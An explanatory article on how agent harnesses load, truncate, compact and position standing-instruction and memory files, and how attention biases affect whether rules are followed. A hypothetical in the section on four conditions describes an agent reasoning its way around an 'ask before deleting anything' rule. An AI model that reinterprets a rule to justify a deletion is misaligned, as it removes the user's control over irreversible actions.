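# How context-window limits affect the standing instructions and memory files of AI agents

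## What a context window is and how standing instructions enter it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software that runs commands, opens files and sends messages. Most agents work under standing instructions, which are rules meant to hold for a whole session or longer, such as "ask before deleting anything". Users and developers usually keep these rules in text files, alongside other files that describe the agent's role or hold its notes from earlier work. The model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum size and must also hold everything else the task requires. A rule can therefore be intact in its file and still have no effect, because something goes wrong while it is being loaded into the window or afterwards.

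### Tokens, the window and the harness

Models take in and produce text as tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and longer words break into several. For the Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts one token at about four characters and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It covers both the input and the reply, so a very long prompt leaves less room for an answer. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text used in training. A model gets its general knowledge from training, but it normally receives a particular user's rules only through the window.

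Nothing in the context window carries over from one call to the next unless the harness supplies it again. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompt, runs its tools and manages its context. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) write in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, that "an agent is a model plus a harness".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the contents of a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the old one. When the user types another message, the harness sends it after all the earlier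 messages and tool results.

If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about five million (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000). Providers reduce the cost by caching, which reuses earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed. Anthropic notes that caching changes the price of those tokens, but they still count toward the window.

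### What shares the window

Everything in a request counts toward the context window: the system prompt (the opening block of instructions to the model), the definitions of the available tools, and every message, including tool results, images and documents. The model's output also counts, including any reasoning it writes before answering. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default. Instruction, identity and memory files share the same space as everything else.

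Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a short session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user asks the agent to fix a login bug, and by the time it reports success, the window holds the following.

| Content | Tokens |
|---|---:|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| Instruction files (one personal, one for the project) | 2,120 |
| Memory file | 680 |
| Tool names, skill descriptions, details of the computer | 850 |
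| The user's request | 45 |
| Four source files that the agent opened | 6,900 |
| Search results and test output | 1,800 |
| Rules for particular folders, messages from a code formatter | 890 |
| The agent's analysis, edits and closing summary | 2,200 |
| **Total** | **19,685** |

About 7,850 of these tokens were in place before the user typed anything. The instruction and memory files that are listed separately take up 2,800 tokens, about 14% of the total after one small repair. That share falls with each additional file the agent opens.

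Leading models in late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists that size for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 tokens for older models such as Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives one million. Windows this large became common only recently. They were an experimental feature when Google launched Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, which prompted Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?*. Anthropic announced general availability for two of its models in March 2026, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

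### Instruction, identity and memory files

An instruction file is a text file of standing instructions that the harness puts into the prompt. Claude Code calls it CLAUDE.md, and Codex calls it AGENTS.md. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares the file to a briefing for a new teammate and suggests including build commands, naming conventions and firm prohibitions. A typical line would forbid tests from writing to the production database.

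An identity file describes who an agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant available through chat services such as Telegram and Discord, keeps this description in SOUL.md. For a hotel's agent, it might read: "You are Juno, the night clerk. Keep answers short, and admit it when you don't know."

A memory file, often called MEMORY.md, holds notes carried from one session to the next, such as "The tests only pass when the local database is running." The agent often writes these notes itself. In OpenClaw, MEMORY.md is supposed to stay a short, curated summary, while detailed daily notes go into separate files.

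In practice, these files are not strictly separate. When a user asks Claude Code to "remember" a rule, it appends the rule to CLAUDE.md, so an agent can write part of its own instruction file. A rule can also end up among the notes in a memory file, which the harness may load differently from the instruction file.

### System prompt or user message

A harness labels each part of the prompt with a role, which indicates how much weight the content should carry. Bolin lists four roles for Codex, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. System and developer text normally comes from the companies and programmers who build the product. The user role covers what a person types, but a harness can also put text there that nobody typed in that session.

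Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt. Codex also sends a project's instructions in the user role, before the person's first request, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* identifies these instructions as AGENTS.md files. Codex reserves the developer role for matters such as file permissions and when to ask for approval. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the OpenClaw harness instead adds AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md to the system prompt itself.

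So the formal rank of the line "ask before deleting anything" can depend on the product. Suppose the user later types "just clear out that folder". In Codex, a rule from AGENTS.md and the new request both have the user role, so the order of roles does not determine which should prevail. A rule in the system prompt outranks the request, at least formally.

Standing instructions can also enter the window when the agent opens a file itself. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of its own agents, reports that the harness injects AGENTS.md, which contains an instruction to open SOUL.md and MEMORY.md as the agent's first action. The identity file, SOUL.md, therefore reaches the window only if the agent opens it.

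### Four conditions for a rule to govern an action

Suppose an agent tidies a family's shared photo folder under the standing instruction "ask before deleting anything". The instruction governs what the agent does only if a lasting record holds it, the context window contains it when the model chooses an action, the model uses it in making that choice, and the action complies with it.

On Monday the father types the rule into the chat, and the agent asks before every deletion that evening. Nobody saves the rule to a file. On Tuesday a new session opens with an empty conversation, and the agent deletes a batch of blurred pictures without asking. The agent can follow a rule typed into the chat for the rest of that session, but the rule has to be saved to carry over to the next one.

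Now suppose the father has put the rule in CLAUDE.md. The rule may still be missing from the context window because the harness cut the file short or a summary of the conversation left it out. It may also be missing because he added it during the session. Claude Code does not reread the file at each turn, and Anthropic warns that an edit takes effect only when the user compacts the conversation, opens the file with a particular command, or starts a new session. Anyone who checks the file after the pictures have gone will see the rule there and may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

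A rule can also be in the context window without affecting the model's decision. Late in a long session, for example, thousands of tokens of file names may follow the rule, and the model may plan to delete duplicate files just as it would have without the rule. If the user asked at that point, the model might well quote the rule word for word. Being able to repeat an instruction is weak evidence that the instruction is shaping the next action.

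The model may also take the rule into account and still break it, which is a failure of compliance. For example, it might reason that moving a picture to the trash is not really deletion, or that the request to "get rid of the duplicates" already gave permission.

The family sees the same missing pictures whether the rule was absent from the window, neglected, or overridden. A log of the exact prompt will show whether the window contained the rule. It is harder to tell whether the model neglected the rule or considered and overrode it, because the difference lies in how the model arrived at its action. Written reasoning that mentions the rule is some evidence that the model considered it, but reasoning that doesn't mention it proves little. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because an agent that never needs to delete anything will comply with a deletion rule even if it never received one.

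All of this applies to rules that depend on the model to follow them. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its system prompt as advisory and refers operators to tool restrictions, approval steps and sandboxing for hard enforcement. If the harness blocks every delete command until a person approves it, the model cannot delete the photographs without approval, whichever of the four conditions fails.

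### How much room the files take

At four characters to a token, an agent with 150,000 characters of instruction, identity and memory files has 37,500 tokens of them. They would fill about 19% of a 200,000-token window and under 4% of a million-token one. Some products would not load all of a collection this large. OpenClaw, for example, limits such files to 60,000 characters in total by default.

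The four-character rule is an average, and the actual count depends on how the model splits text. The website AI Toolbox reports that a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with the tokenizer, or text-splitting software, that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. If a word takes six characters, including its space, the same files come to about 45,000 tokens. That is modestly more than the four-character rule gives, but the files still fit easily, taking up 4.5% of a million-token window.

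The agent's work takes up most of a large window. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If each call and its result add 2,000 tokens, an agent that starts with 37,500 tokens of files fills a 200,000-token window after about 80 calls and a million-token window after about 480. The larger window only delays the problem for the harness. Anthropic's service rejects a prompt that exceeds the window and cuts off a reply that reaches the limit.

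Operators also have reasons to stay well below the maximum. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. OpenAI also charges twice as much per input token for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Claude Code lets users set a lower threshold for shortening the conversation, such as 500,000 tokens, and Anthropic says that shortening works the same way with a million-token window. Harnesses keep within the limit in three main ways.

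Truncation cuts text at a size limit, regardless of its content. For example, OpenClaw loads a shortened copy of an oversized file and marks the cut, while the full version stays on disk.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. A rule that the user typed only in that part of the chat is lost if the shorter version leaves it out.

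Retrieval leaves text in storage and fetches it into the window when it seems relevant. OpenClaw handles its daily notes this way, so they take up no space in the window until the agent looks them up. A rule kept in those notes does not affect what the agent does before then.

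## What agent products load, cut and reload

A harness can truncate a file when loading it into the prompt, and these cuts have little to do with the size of the context window. By default, Codex accepts 32 KiB of project instructions, or about 8,200 tokens, which is under 1% of a million-token window. Switching to a model with a larger window doesn't change that limit.

The table lists the default limits in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The Codex figures come from May 2026 documentation, and the Claude Code and OpenClaw figures come from September 2026 documentation.

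| Product and file | Default limit | What reaches the prompt when the text is too long | Who gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | 4 MiB per file | Nothing from that file | Nobody, as far as the documentation shows |
| Claude Code, MEMORY.md | 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first | The beginning | The model, after it writes to the file |
| Codex, AGENTS.md | 32 KiB for all project files together | The files nearest the repository root | Nobody, as far as the documentation shows |
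| OpenClaw, all injected files | 20,000 characters per file, 60,000 in total | The beginning and the end, in code from early 2026 | The model, in general terms; the operator can look up details |
| Hermes, MEMORY.md and USER.md | 2,200 and 1,375 characters | The agent cannot save the excess | The model, when its write fails |

Some of these limits are set in bytes and others in characters. The two are nearly the same for plain English, but in UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. Codex's 32 KiB therefore holds about 32,800 characters of English but only about 16,400 of Russian or 10,900 of Chinese.

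### Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files in order from the broadest scope to the most specific: the organisation's policy, the user's personal file, the project's file, and the user's private file for that project. It also checks every directory above the one where the session starts, so a session in `shop/payments` gets `shop/CLAUDE.md` first and then `shop/payments/CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code joins all these files instead of replacing one with another, so if two rules conflict, the model gets both and may pick one arbitrarily.

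A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which load in full at launch, so splitting a long file into imports saves no tokens. The harness strips HTML comments outside code blocks, so maintainers can leave notes for each other there without using tokens. A rule inside such a comment does not reach the model unless the model opens the file.

The 4 MiB limit hardly matters in practice, because a file that size would come to more than a million tokens and fill the entire context window. An overlong CLAUDE.md is therefore loaded whole. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines, since longer files take up more context and the model follows them less well.

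Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of MEMORY.md. A file whose lines average more than about 125 bytes reaches the size limit before the line limit. If the agent adds each new entry at the bottom, the newest entries are the first to be left out. After the agent writes to the file, the harness measures it and sends a reminder if the file is close to a limit. If the file is already over, the write still succeeds, but the model gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the file. Anthropic doesn't describe any such check for edits made by hand.

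Accounts differ on where Claude Code puts a rule that a user asks it to "remember". According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, it saves the rule in the agent's own memory directory, and in CLAUDE.md only if the user asks for that file. The location affects how much of the rule loads, because MEMORY.md is an index with one line for each memory, and the agent has to open a separate file to read the full note.

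The file's name can matter as much as its length. In September 2026, Claude Code ignored AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imported or linked to it, so a team that had written its rules for Codex could have tried Claude Code with none of them loaded. By November, Anthropic listed AGENTS.md as a file that can load in place of CLAUDE.md. Users can run `/context` to see which instruction and memory files loaded into the session.

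### Codex

Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it first takes a personal file from the user's home directory, then walks from the root of the repository down to the directory where the user launched it. It uses at most one file from each directory and joins the files with blank lines. If a directory holds both AGENTS.md and AGENTS.override.md, Codex uses only AGENTS.override.md.

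OpenAI says the files closest to the working directory override the others because they come later in the prompt. Barbaste and colleagues found that this precedence depends only on their position. When files conflict, the harness relies on the model to give the later rule more weight and does not resolve the conflict itself.

Suppose an online shop keeps a 26 KiB AGENTS.md at the root of its repository and a 10 KiB one in the folder for its payments service. When a developer starts Codex in the payments folder, Codex loads the root file first, which leaves 6 KiB of the 32 KiB limit for the payments file. Codex keeps all of the root file, which has the most general advice, and cuts 4 KiB, or 40%, of the payments file.

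That calculation assumes that Codex fills the remaining space with the beginning of the payments file, but OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt. OpenAI says that Codex "stops adding files" when their combined size reaches the limit, but its troubleshooting advice refers to instructions being "truncated". If Codex left out any file that did not fit in full, it would load none of the payments file.

OpenAI's sample rules show what such a loss could mean. One forbids the agent to rotate API keys, the passwords that programs use with each other, without notifying the security channel. If that line were in the last 4 KiB, Codex would work on the payments code without it. Another rule tells Codex to test the payments service with `make test-payments` instead of the general command `npm test`. Losing this line could be harder to notice, because the general command would still be in an earlier file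 and nothing would indicate that the payments service needs a different one.

OpenAI suggests asking Codex to summarise its instructions or to list the files it has loaded. If the payments file were partly cut, it would probably still appear in that list, so asking Codex for the last rule in the file is a better test.

OpenAI suggests raising the limit, which its example doubles to 65,536 bytes, or splitting instructions across nested directories. Splitting helps only if it moves text out of the folders that Codex reads for a session. If 8 KiB of the shop's root file concerns the search service, moving it to the search folder cuts the instructions loaded in a payments session from 36 KiB to 28 KiB. Moving it to a folder between the root and the payments service would leave the total unchanged.

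### OpenClaw

OpenClaw injects up to eight files, including AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. Each file is limited to 20,000 characters and all files together to 60,000, so three files at the limit use up the total.

OpenClaw's limits changed repeatedly during 2026. Early in the year, the code change *feat: add configurable bootstrap truncation* raised the limit per file from 4,000 to 20,000 characters. In March, the total limit was 150,000 characters. By May, the defaults had fallen to 12,000 per file and 60,000 in total. By July, the limit per file was back to 20,000, and in September OpenClaw's *Configuration* page on the agent workspace still gave limits of 20,000 per file and 60,000 in total. With default settings, an unedited 15,000-character SOUL.md would have reached the model whole in March, in part in May, and whole again in July.

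When a file is too long, OpenClaw's early-2026 code removes text from the middle. It keeps a beginning equal to 70% of the limit and an end equal to 20%, and between them it places a marker with an instruction for the model to read the named file for the full content. At the current limit of 20,000 characters, it keeps the first 14,000 and the last 4,000, so a file one character over the limit loses 2,001 characters. OpenClaw's later documentation still mentions a marker but gives no proportions, so the split may have changed.

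Where a rule is safe therefore depends on the product. Claude Code and OpenClaw both keep the first lines of an overlong MEMORY.md. Claude Code drops the last lines, but OpenClaw keeps them, at least under that code.

OpenClaw also warns the model more explicitly than the other three products do. Whenever it has cut a file, it adds a notice to the system prompt that some files are incomplete and that the model should read them directly. The notice deliberately omits the file names, the sizes and the cause, which the operator can find in logs and status reports. The agent therefore has to work out which file is incomplete and open it before it acts. In July, operators could still turn the warning off, but by September they no longer could.

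OpenClaw can also run its agents on the Codex harness, which loads AGENTS.md by its own procedure, presumably under its own 32 KiB limit. MEMORY.md normally stays out of the prompt, and the model instead gets a short note directing it to the memory tools. Switching harnesses may therefore change which rules the agent starts with, even though the workspace is the same.

### Hermes

Hermes limits its memory files when the agent writes to them, so it doesn't need to cut them when they load. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, MEMORY.md can hold at most 2,200 characters, or about 800 tokens, and USER.md, which describes the user, at most 1,375 characters, or about 500 tokens. If an entry would put a file over its limit, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent has to merge or delete entries before trying again. Nous Research's *Troubleshooting Agent Quality* adds that the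 heading above the notes in the prompt shows how full the file is, for example 1,474 of 2,200 characters.

This makes the loss visible while there is still time to choose what to give up, but the model makes that choice. If a standing instruction has ended up among the notes, the agent may shorten or delete it to make room for other notes.

Hermes copies both files into the system prompt when a session starts and does not update that copy during the session. Barbaste and colleagues explain that this keeps the provider's cache valid. A note that the agent saves mid-session is written to disk immediately but enters the system prompt only in the next session.

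### Files that never load

Harnesses also leave out entire files for reasons unrelated to size. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes looks for `.hermes.md`, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and `.cursorrules` in that order and uses only the first project file it finds. Adding a short `.hermes.md` to a project therefore disables a long existing AGENTS.md. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that Hermes always loads SOUL.md separately, so this rule doesn't affect it.

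Hermes also scans its project files for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to plant commands for the model, and blocks the whole file if it finds a match. A legitimate security rule that quotes a typical attack might trigger the scan and get the other rules in the file blocked too. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, loads its GEMINI.md files only if the user has marked the folder as trusted.

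A sub-agent, which a main agent starts for part of a task, often receives less context than the main agent. OpenClaw gives sub-agents only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. If the hotel's agent has a rule in SOUL.md never to message guests at night, a sub-agent handling bookings does not receive the rule from that file. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent does not get the main conversation's memory notes, but a fork does because it inherits the whole conversation.

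### When compaction fires

In a long session, compaction replaces most of what has accumulated in the agent's context since the initial loading. Barbaste and colleagues studied the July 2026 versions of eleven harnesses. In seven of them, a model summarises the older part of the conversation when the token count passes a threshold. The seven are Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Hermes, Mistral Vibe and the open-source agents Pi and OpenCode. OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar mechanism.

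Harnesses compact at widely different thresholds, and the table shows the defaults for four of them. The figures for Hermes come from Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, those for OpenClaw from its *Compaction behavior and settings*, and the others from Barbaste and colleagues.

| Harness | Trigger | 200,000-token window | Million-token window |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini CLI | Half the window | 100,000 | 500,000 |
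| Hermes | Half the window | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| OpenClaw | 20,000 tokens below the limit | 180,000 | 980,000 |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens below the limit | 183,616 | 983,616 |

The agent in the earlier example has 37,500 tokens of files and adds 2,000 tokens with each tool call. With a 200,000-token window, it would reach the threshold after 32 calls in Hermes and 72 in OpenClaw.

The figures for Claude Code are less certain. Anthropic does not publish its source code, so Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulating snapshot. In that snapshot, compaction began when the estimated token count came within 13,000 tokens of the usable window's limit. Anthropic gives no single number and says the threshold depends on the model and configuration. Its documentation is the better guide to the current product. Claude Code can also compact a conversation that the user has left idle.

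Several harnesses have a second trigger for compaction in case the first comes too late. Mistral Vibe checks its threshold before each turn and also compacts if the window overflows mid-turn. OpenClaw compacts and retries when the provider rejects a prompt as too long. Hermes has a backup trigger at 85% of the window for conversations that grow between turns, such as a group chat that fills up overnight.

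At one extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, never compacts its message history. At the other, Aider, an open-source coding assistant, summarises the older half of the history once it passes 1,024 tokens by default and leaves the newer half unchanged.

Instruction files can make compaction happen much sooner on a model with a small context window. OpenClaw limits its reserve to a quarter of the window, so a model with a 32,000-token window compacts at 24,000 tokens. Injected files that use the full 60,000-character allowance take up about 15,000 of those tokens, which leaves about 9,000 for the tool definitions, the rest of the system prompt and the conversation.

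Users may not notice that compaction has happened. By default, OpenClaw doesn't show notices when compaction starts and finishes, according to its *Configuration* page on compaction. Nous Research removed the warnings that Hermes used to give the model as the window filled, because they led models to give up early on complex tasks. After the first compaction, Hermes adds a note to the system prompt that earlier turns have been shortened.

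### What survives compaction or comes back

The effect of compaction on a rule depends largely on where the harness has placed it. Compaction replaces message history with a summary but leaves the system prompt intact. In OpenClaw's default mode, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md enter the system prompt on every turn, so compaction doesn't change them, though any text cut during loading stays missing. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, so it has to restore the file after compaction.

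Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md at the root of the project from disk after each compaction. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders and path-scoped rules (which apply only to files whose names match a pattern) enter the message history when the agent works with a matching file. Compaction summarises them along with the rest of the history, and they return in full when the agent next opens a file to which they apply.

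After compaction, the agent has only what the summary kept of a subfolder's CLAUDE.md file until it reads a file in that subfolder. Suppose the CLAUDE.md file in a photo folder contains the rule "ask before deleting anything". The agent could delete a batch of pictures with a single shell command without opening a file there. Anthropic states that path-scoped rules load when the agent reads a matching file, not on every tool use, so the command alone would probably not reload the rule. If a rule must persist, Anthropic advises users to move it to the root file or remove its path restriction.

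A skill is a set of instructions for a recurring task, which Claude Code loads when the task comes up. After compaction, Claude Code restores the skills that the agent has used but cuts long ones to a fixed size, keeping the beginning. If the skills together exceed a total budget, it drops those that the agent used least recently. A final step such as "show the user the draft before sending" may therefore be lost if it comes at the end of a long skill.

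Claude Code also restores up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing those modified most recently. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Barbaste and colleagues found the same five-file limit in their snapshot, along with a combined budget of 50,000 tokens. Selecting by modification time suits source code under repair, but an identity file that the agent opened at the start rarely changes, so five recently edited files would push it off the list.

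Rules that a user typed into the chat depend on yet another choice. Most harnesses keep a recent stretch of conversation word for word:

- Gemini CLI keeps the most recent 30% of the history.
- Pi and OpenClaw keep about 20,000 tokens.
- OpenCode keeps the last two user turns.

A rule from early in a long session falls outside all of these and survives only if the summary includes it.

Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary, so that the original goals of the task survive. A rule that the user typed an hour ago can therefore return in the user's own words. This usually adds little text, because people type far less than tools produce. The method does not restore rules that reached the agent in other ways, such as through a file it opened.

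Hermes protects the first exchange as well as the most recent one. Nous Research describes four steps:

1. The harness replaces older tool results of more than 200 characters with a short placeholder.
2. It sets aside the system prompt, the first exchange and a recent stretch, which is about 20,000 tokens on a 200,000-token window.
3. A model summarises everything in between under fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.
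4. The harness joins the protected parts and the summary into a new, shorter history.

A rule in the user's opening message therefore survives word for word, while the same rule in the third message reaches the model only through the summary. The heading for constraints at least prompts the summarising model to look for such rules. OpenCode's summary has headings for the objective, important details, the state of the work, the next move and relevant files, but none for constraints.

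The third step can fail. If the model that writes the summary has a smaller window than the main model, the provider may reject the request as too long. Hermes then logs a warning and drops the middle of the conversation without a summary. Nous Research calls this mismatch the most common cause of poor compaction in Hermes. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes closes the old session and links a new one to it, so the text still exists. The agent would have to search the old session to find the rule again.

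Nous Research confirms that compaction can also make a Hermes agent forget a fact it saved earlier in the same session. Suppose a user says "remember that the Friday report goes to Lena first". The agent saves the note to disk, but the system prompt still contains the copy of MEMORY.md from the start of the session. The agent therefore knows about Lena only from the conversation, and it can forget the instruction once compaction removes that part.

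OpenClaw takes two precautions against losses of this kind. Before it compacts automatically, it gives the agent a silent turn to save lasting information to its memory files. In safeguard mode, it also checks the finished summary for the required structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers such as ticket numbers. A summary could still pass this check without the instruction "Ask before deleting anything", because the instruction doesn't fall into any of these categories.

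OpenClaw's two October pages conflict on what happens when no summary passes. According to the settings page, the harness keeps the original history and reports a failure, but according to the technical reference, it stores the best attempt and warns the user that older details may be missing.

OpenClaw can also reinsert chosen sections of AGENTS.md after compaction. In OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable (#34556)*, from March 2026, the default sections were "Session Startup" and "Red Lines". By October, OpenClaw reinserted nothing unless the operator named the sections. It also limits the reinserted text to 1,800 characters, so a long "Red Lines" section may not return in full even when the operator names it.

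## How an instruction's position in the prompt changes its effect

Even when a rule reaches the context window intact, its position there can change how much it influences the model. A position effect is a difference in how a model uses the same text at different points in the window. Experimenters measure it by moving a sentence within an otherwise unchanged prompt and comparing the model's behavior.

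Truncation also depends on position, but it removes the text from the prompt. If OpenClaw cuts a rule from the middle of an overlong SOUL.md, raising the file limit will restore it, but a higher limit won't help if the rule is already in the prompt and the model neglects it because of its position.

### The U-shaped curve

Early research suggested that language models mostly use recent text. Liu and colleagues cited several such studies in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), then found that the models of the day also favoured text at the start of the prompt.

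*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) describes the two tests that Liu and colleagues ran. In one, the model received a question and a set of documents, and the experimenters varied the position of the only document that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or the end and lowest when it was in the middle. In the other test, the model had to find the value for a given key in a long list of key-value pairs. No model did equally well at every position in either test.

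Liu and colleagues also tried stating the request both before and after the material. This solved the problem for the list of pairs but barely helped with the documents.

Baker and colleagues extended the test to questions that need two to four documents, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and two smaller models. Accuracy was generally higher when the relevant documents were adjacent than when irrelevant ones separated them. Agents might have similar trouble combining a rule in one file with its exception in another, although this experiment involved only facts.

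### How a model weighs earlier text

Language models draw on earlier text through a computation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. When it processes token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights:

weight of token *j* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*) over every token *m* up to *i*

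The product *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* is high when the query and the key match well. The length of each list is *d*. The exponential function makes every term positive and widens the gap between good and poor matches. The model then multiplies the value of each of these tokens by its weight and passes on the sum.

The attention weights add up to one. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, they receive about 79%, 11% and 11% of the weight. A rule affects the next word only if some of this weight falls on its tokens, or on later tokens that contain information from it. Each layer of the model repeats this computation in many parallel units, called heads, so a rule that gets little weight in one head may get more in another.

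A model's bias towards the start or end of the prompt must come from which tokens it can compare, how it encodes their order, or what it learned in training, because comparing queries with keys does not by itself favour any position.

### Causes built into the model

The restriction to tokens "up to *i*" is the causal mask, and it favours early text. Every token can draw on the first token, but no earlier token can draw on the last. If each of 1,000 tokens spread its weight evenly over every token it could draw on, the first token would receive about 7.5 units of weight in total, the 500th about 0.7 and the last 0.001. Information from early text therefore has many more routes to the next word.

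Residual connections have the opposite effect, favoring the end of the prompt. Each layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the newest tokens keep much of their own content. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) cites a proof by Herasimchyk and colleagues that the mask produces a preference for the start and residual connections produce one for the end. Their predicted curves correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with measurements from trained models.

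Position encodings mark where tokens stand relative to one another. In the common rotary method, attention scores tend to fall with distance, which favours recent text. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested the effects of position encodings and the attention mask separately. They gave the model Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the mask so that the pair the model needed could not draw on any earlier text, as if it came first in the list. Attention to that pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy improved wherever the pair stood. Relabelling the pair's position as last helped only somewhat, and relabelling it as first did harm when the pair stood near the end. The mask therefore has its own effect, which carries forward from layer to layer.

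The bias toward recent text grows in the later layers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) estimated how much each word in a ten-word passage contributed to the prediction of the next one. In early layers, the last two words contributed roughly 30 to 40% of the total. In the final layer, the last word alone contributed nearly all of it. Scrambling the words left the pattern almost unchanged, so it didn't depend on the text's meaning. The four models were small or old, and the next word often does depend on the one before it.

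Attention sinks add weight at the start of the prompt. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when no token is a useful match, the weight still has to go somewhere, and in most models it goes to the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. That token is normally a marker without meaning, so a rule on the first line of the system prompt does not receive this share.

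Engineers can remove most of the sink with a gate that lets an attention head output nothing. In the same comparison, the gate reduced the sink's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Removing the sink may not make a model use its context window more evenly. Rizwan and colleagues trained four very small models and found that the strength of the sink and the preference for certain positions changed independently. Their results are weak evidence about large models, because the gate did not reproduce its published effect in the small ones.

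### Recall demands in training

Models may also learn these preferences from the tasks in their training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, a paper with the same main title as the 2023 one, tested this idea with exercises from research on human memory. They trained two versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, using three tasks:

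- In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally.
- In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items, so items near the end mattered more.
- In the combined task, it had to do both.

After training on free recall, all three models recalled nearly every item but tended to start with the first ones. After training on running span, they favored the end of the list. After training on the combined task, the GPT-2 models had a U-shaped recall curve, with better recall at the start and end of the list than in the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost the whole list, but started from either end. A task in which models filled in missing parts of a sequence gave similar results.

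The preference for the end follows from a task that rewards recent items. The preference for the start needs another explanation, since free recall rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes the list strictly from left to right, also favoured the start. T5, whose encoder processes the list in both directions, did not. This supports the view that the preference for the start comes from one-directional processing combined with a task that requires recalling every item.

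They then disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, especially for the first item, and the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve on the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. These results link the sink to the preference for the start more closely than Rizwan and colleagues' results do. The intervention broadly disturbed whole attention layers, but disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage.

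The experiment shows that a mixture of recall demands is enough to produce a U-shaped curve in a small model. It doesn't show that ordinary training text contains the same mixture, and none of the tasks required a model to obey a rule.

### Correcting the bias

If position distorts attention, correcting for the distortion should help a model find text in the middle. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Vicuna-7B with questions and 20 documents. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention, even after the experimenters shuffled them. When the answer was in the middle and the model got it wrong, the document its reply most resembled was among the ten with the most attention in 74% of cases.

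Hsieh and colleagues treated a model's attention to a document as the sum of the document's relevance, a bias for its position, and noise. To estimate the bias, they put the same meaningless document at each position in turn and measured the attention it received. They then subtracted this from the attention to the real document at the same position.

With the answer in the middle of 20 documents, the three documents with the most raw attention included the right one 20.5% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice of three. After the correction, the figure rose to 68.3%. The model's raw attention evidently did reflect which document was relevant, but the effect of position outweighed that signal. When Hsieh and colleagues applied the correction while the model was generating its answers, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher than with existing methods.

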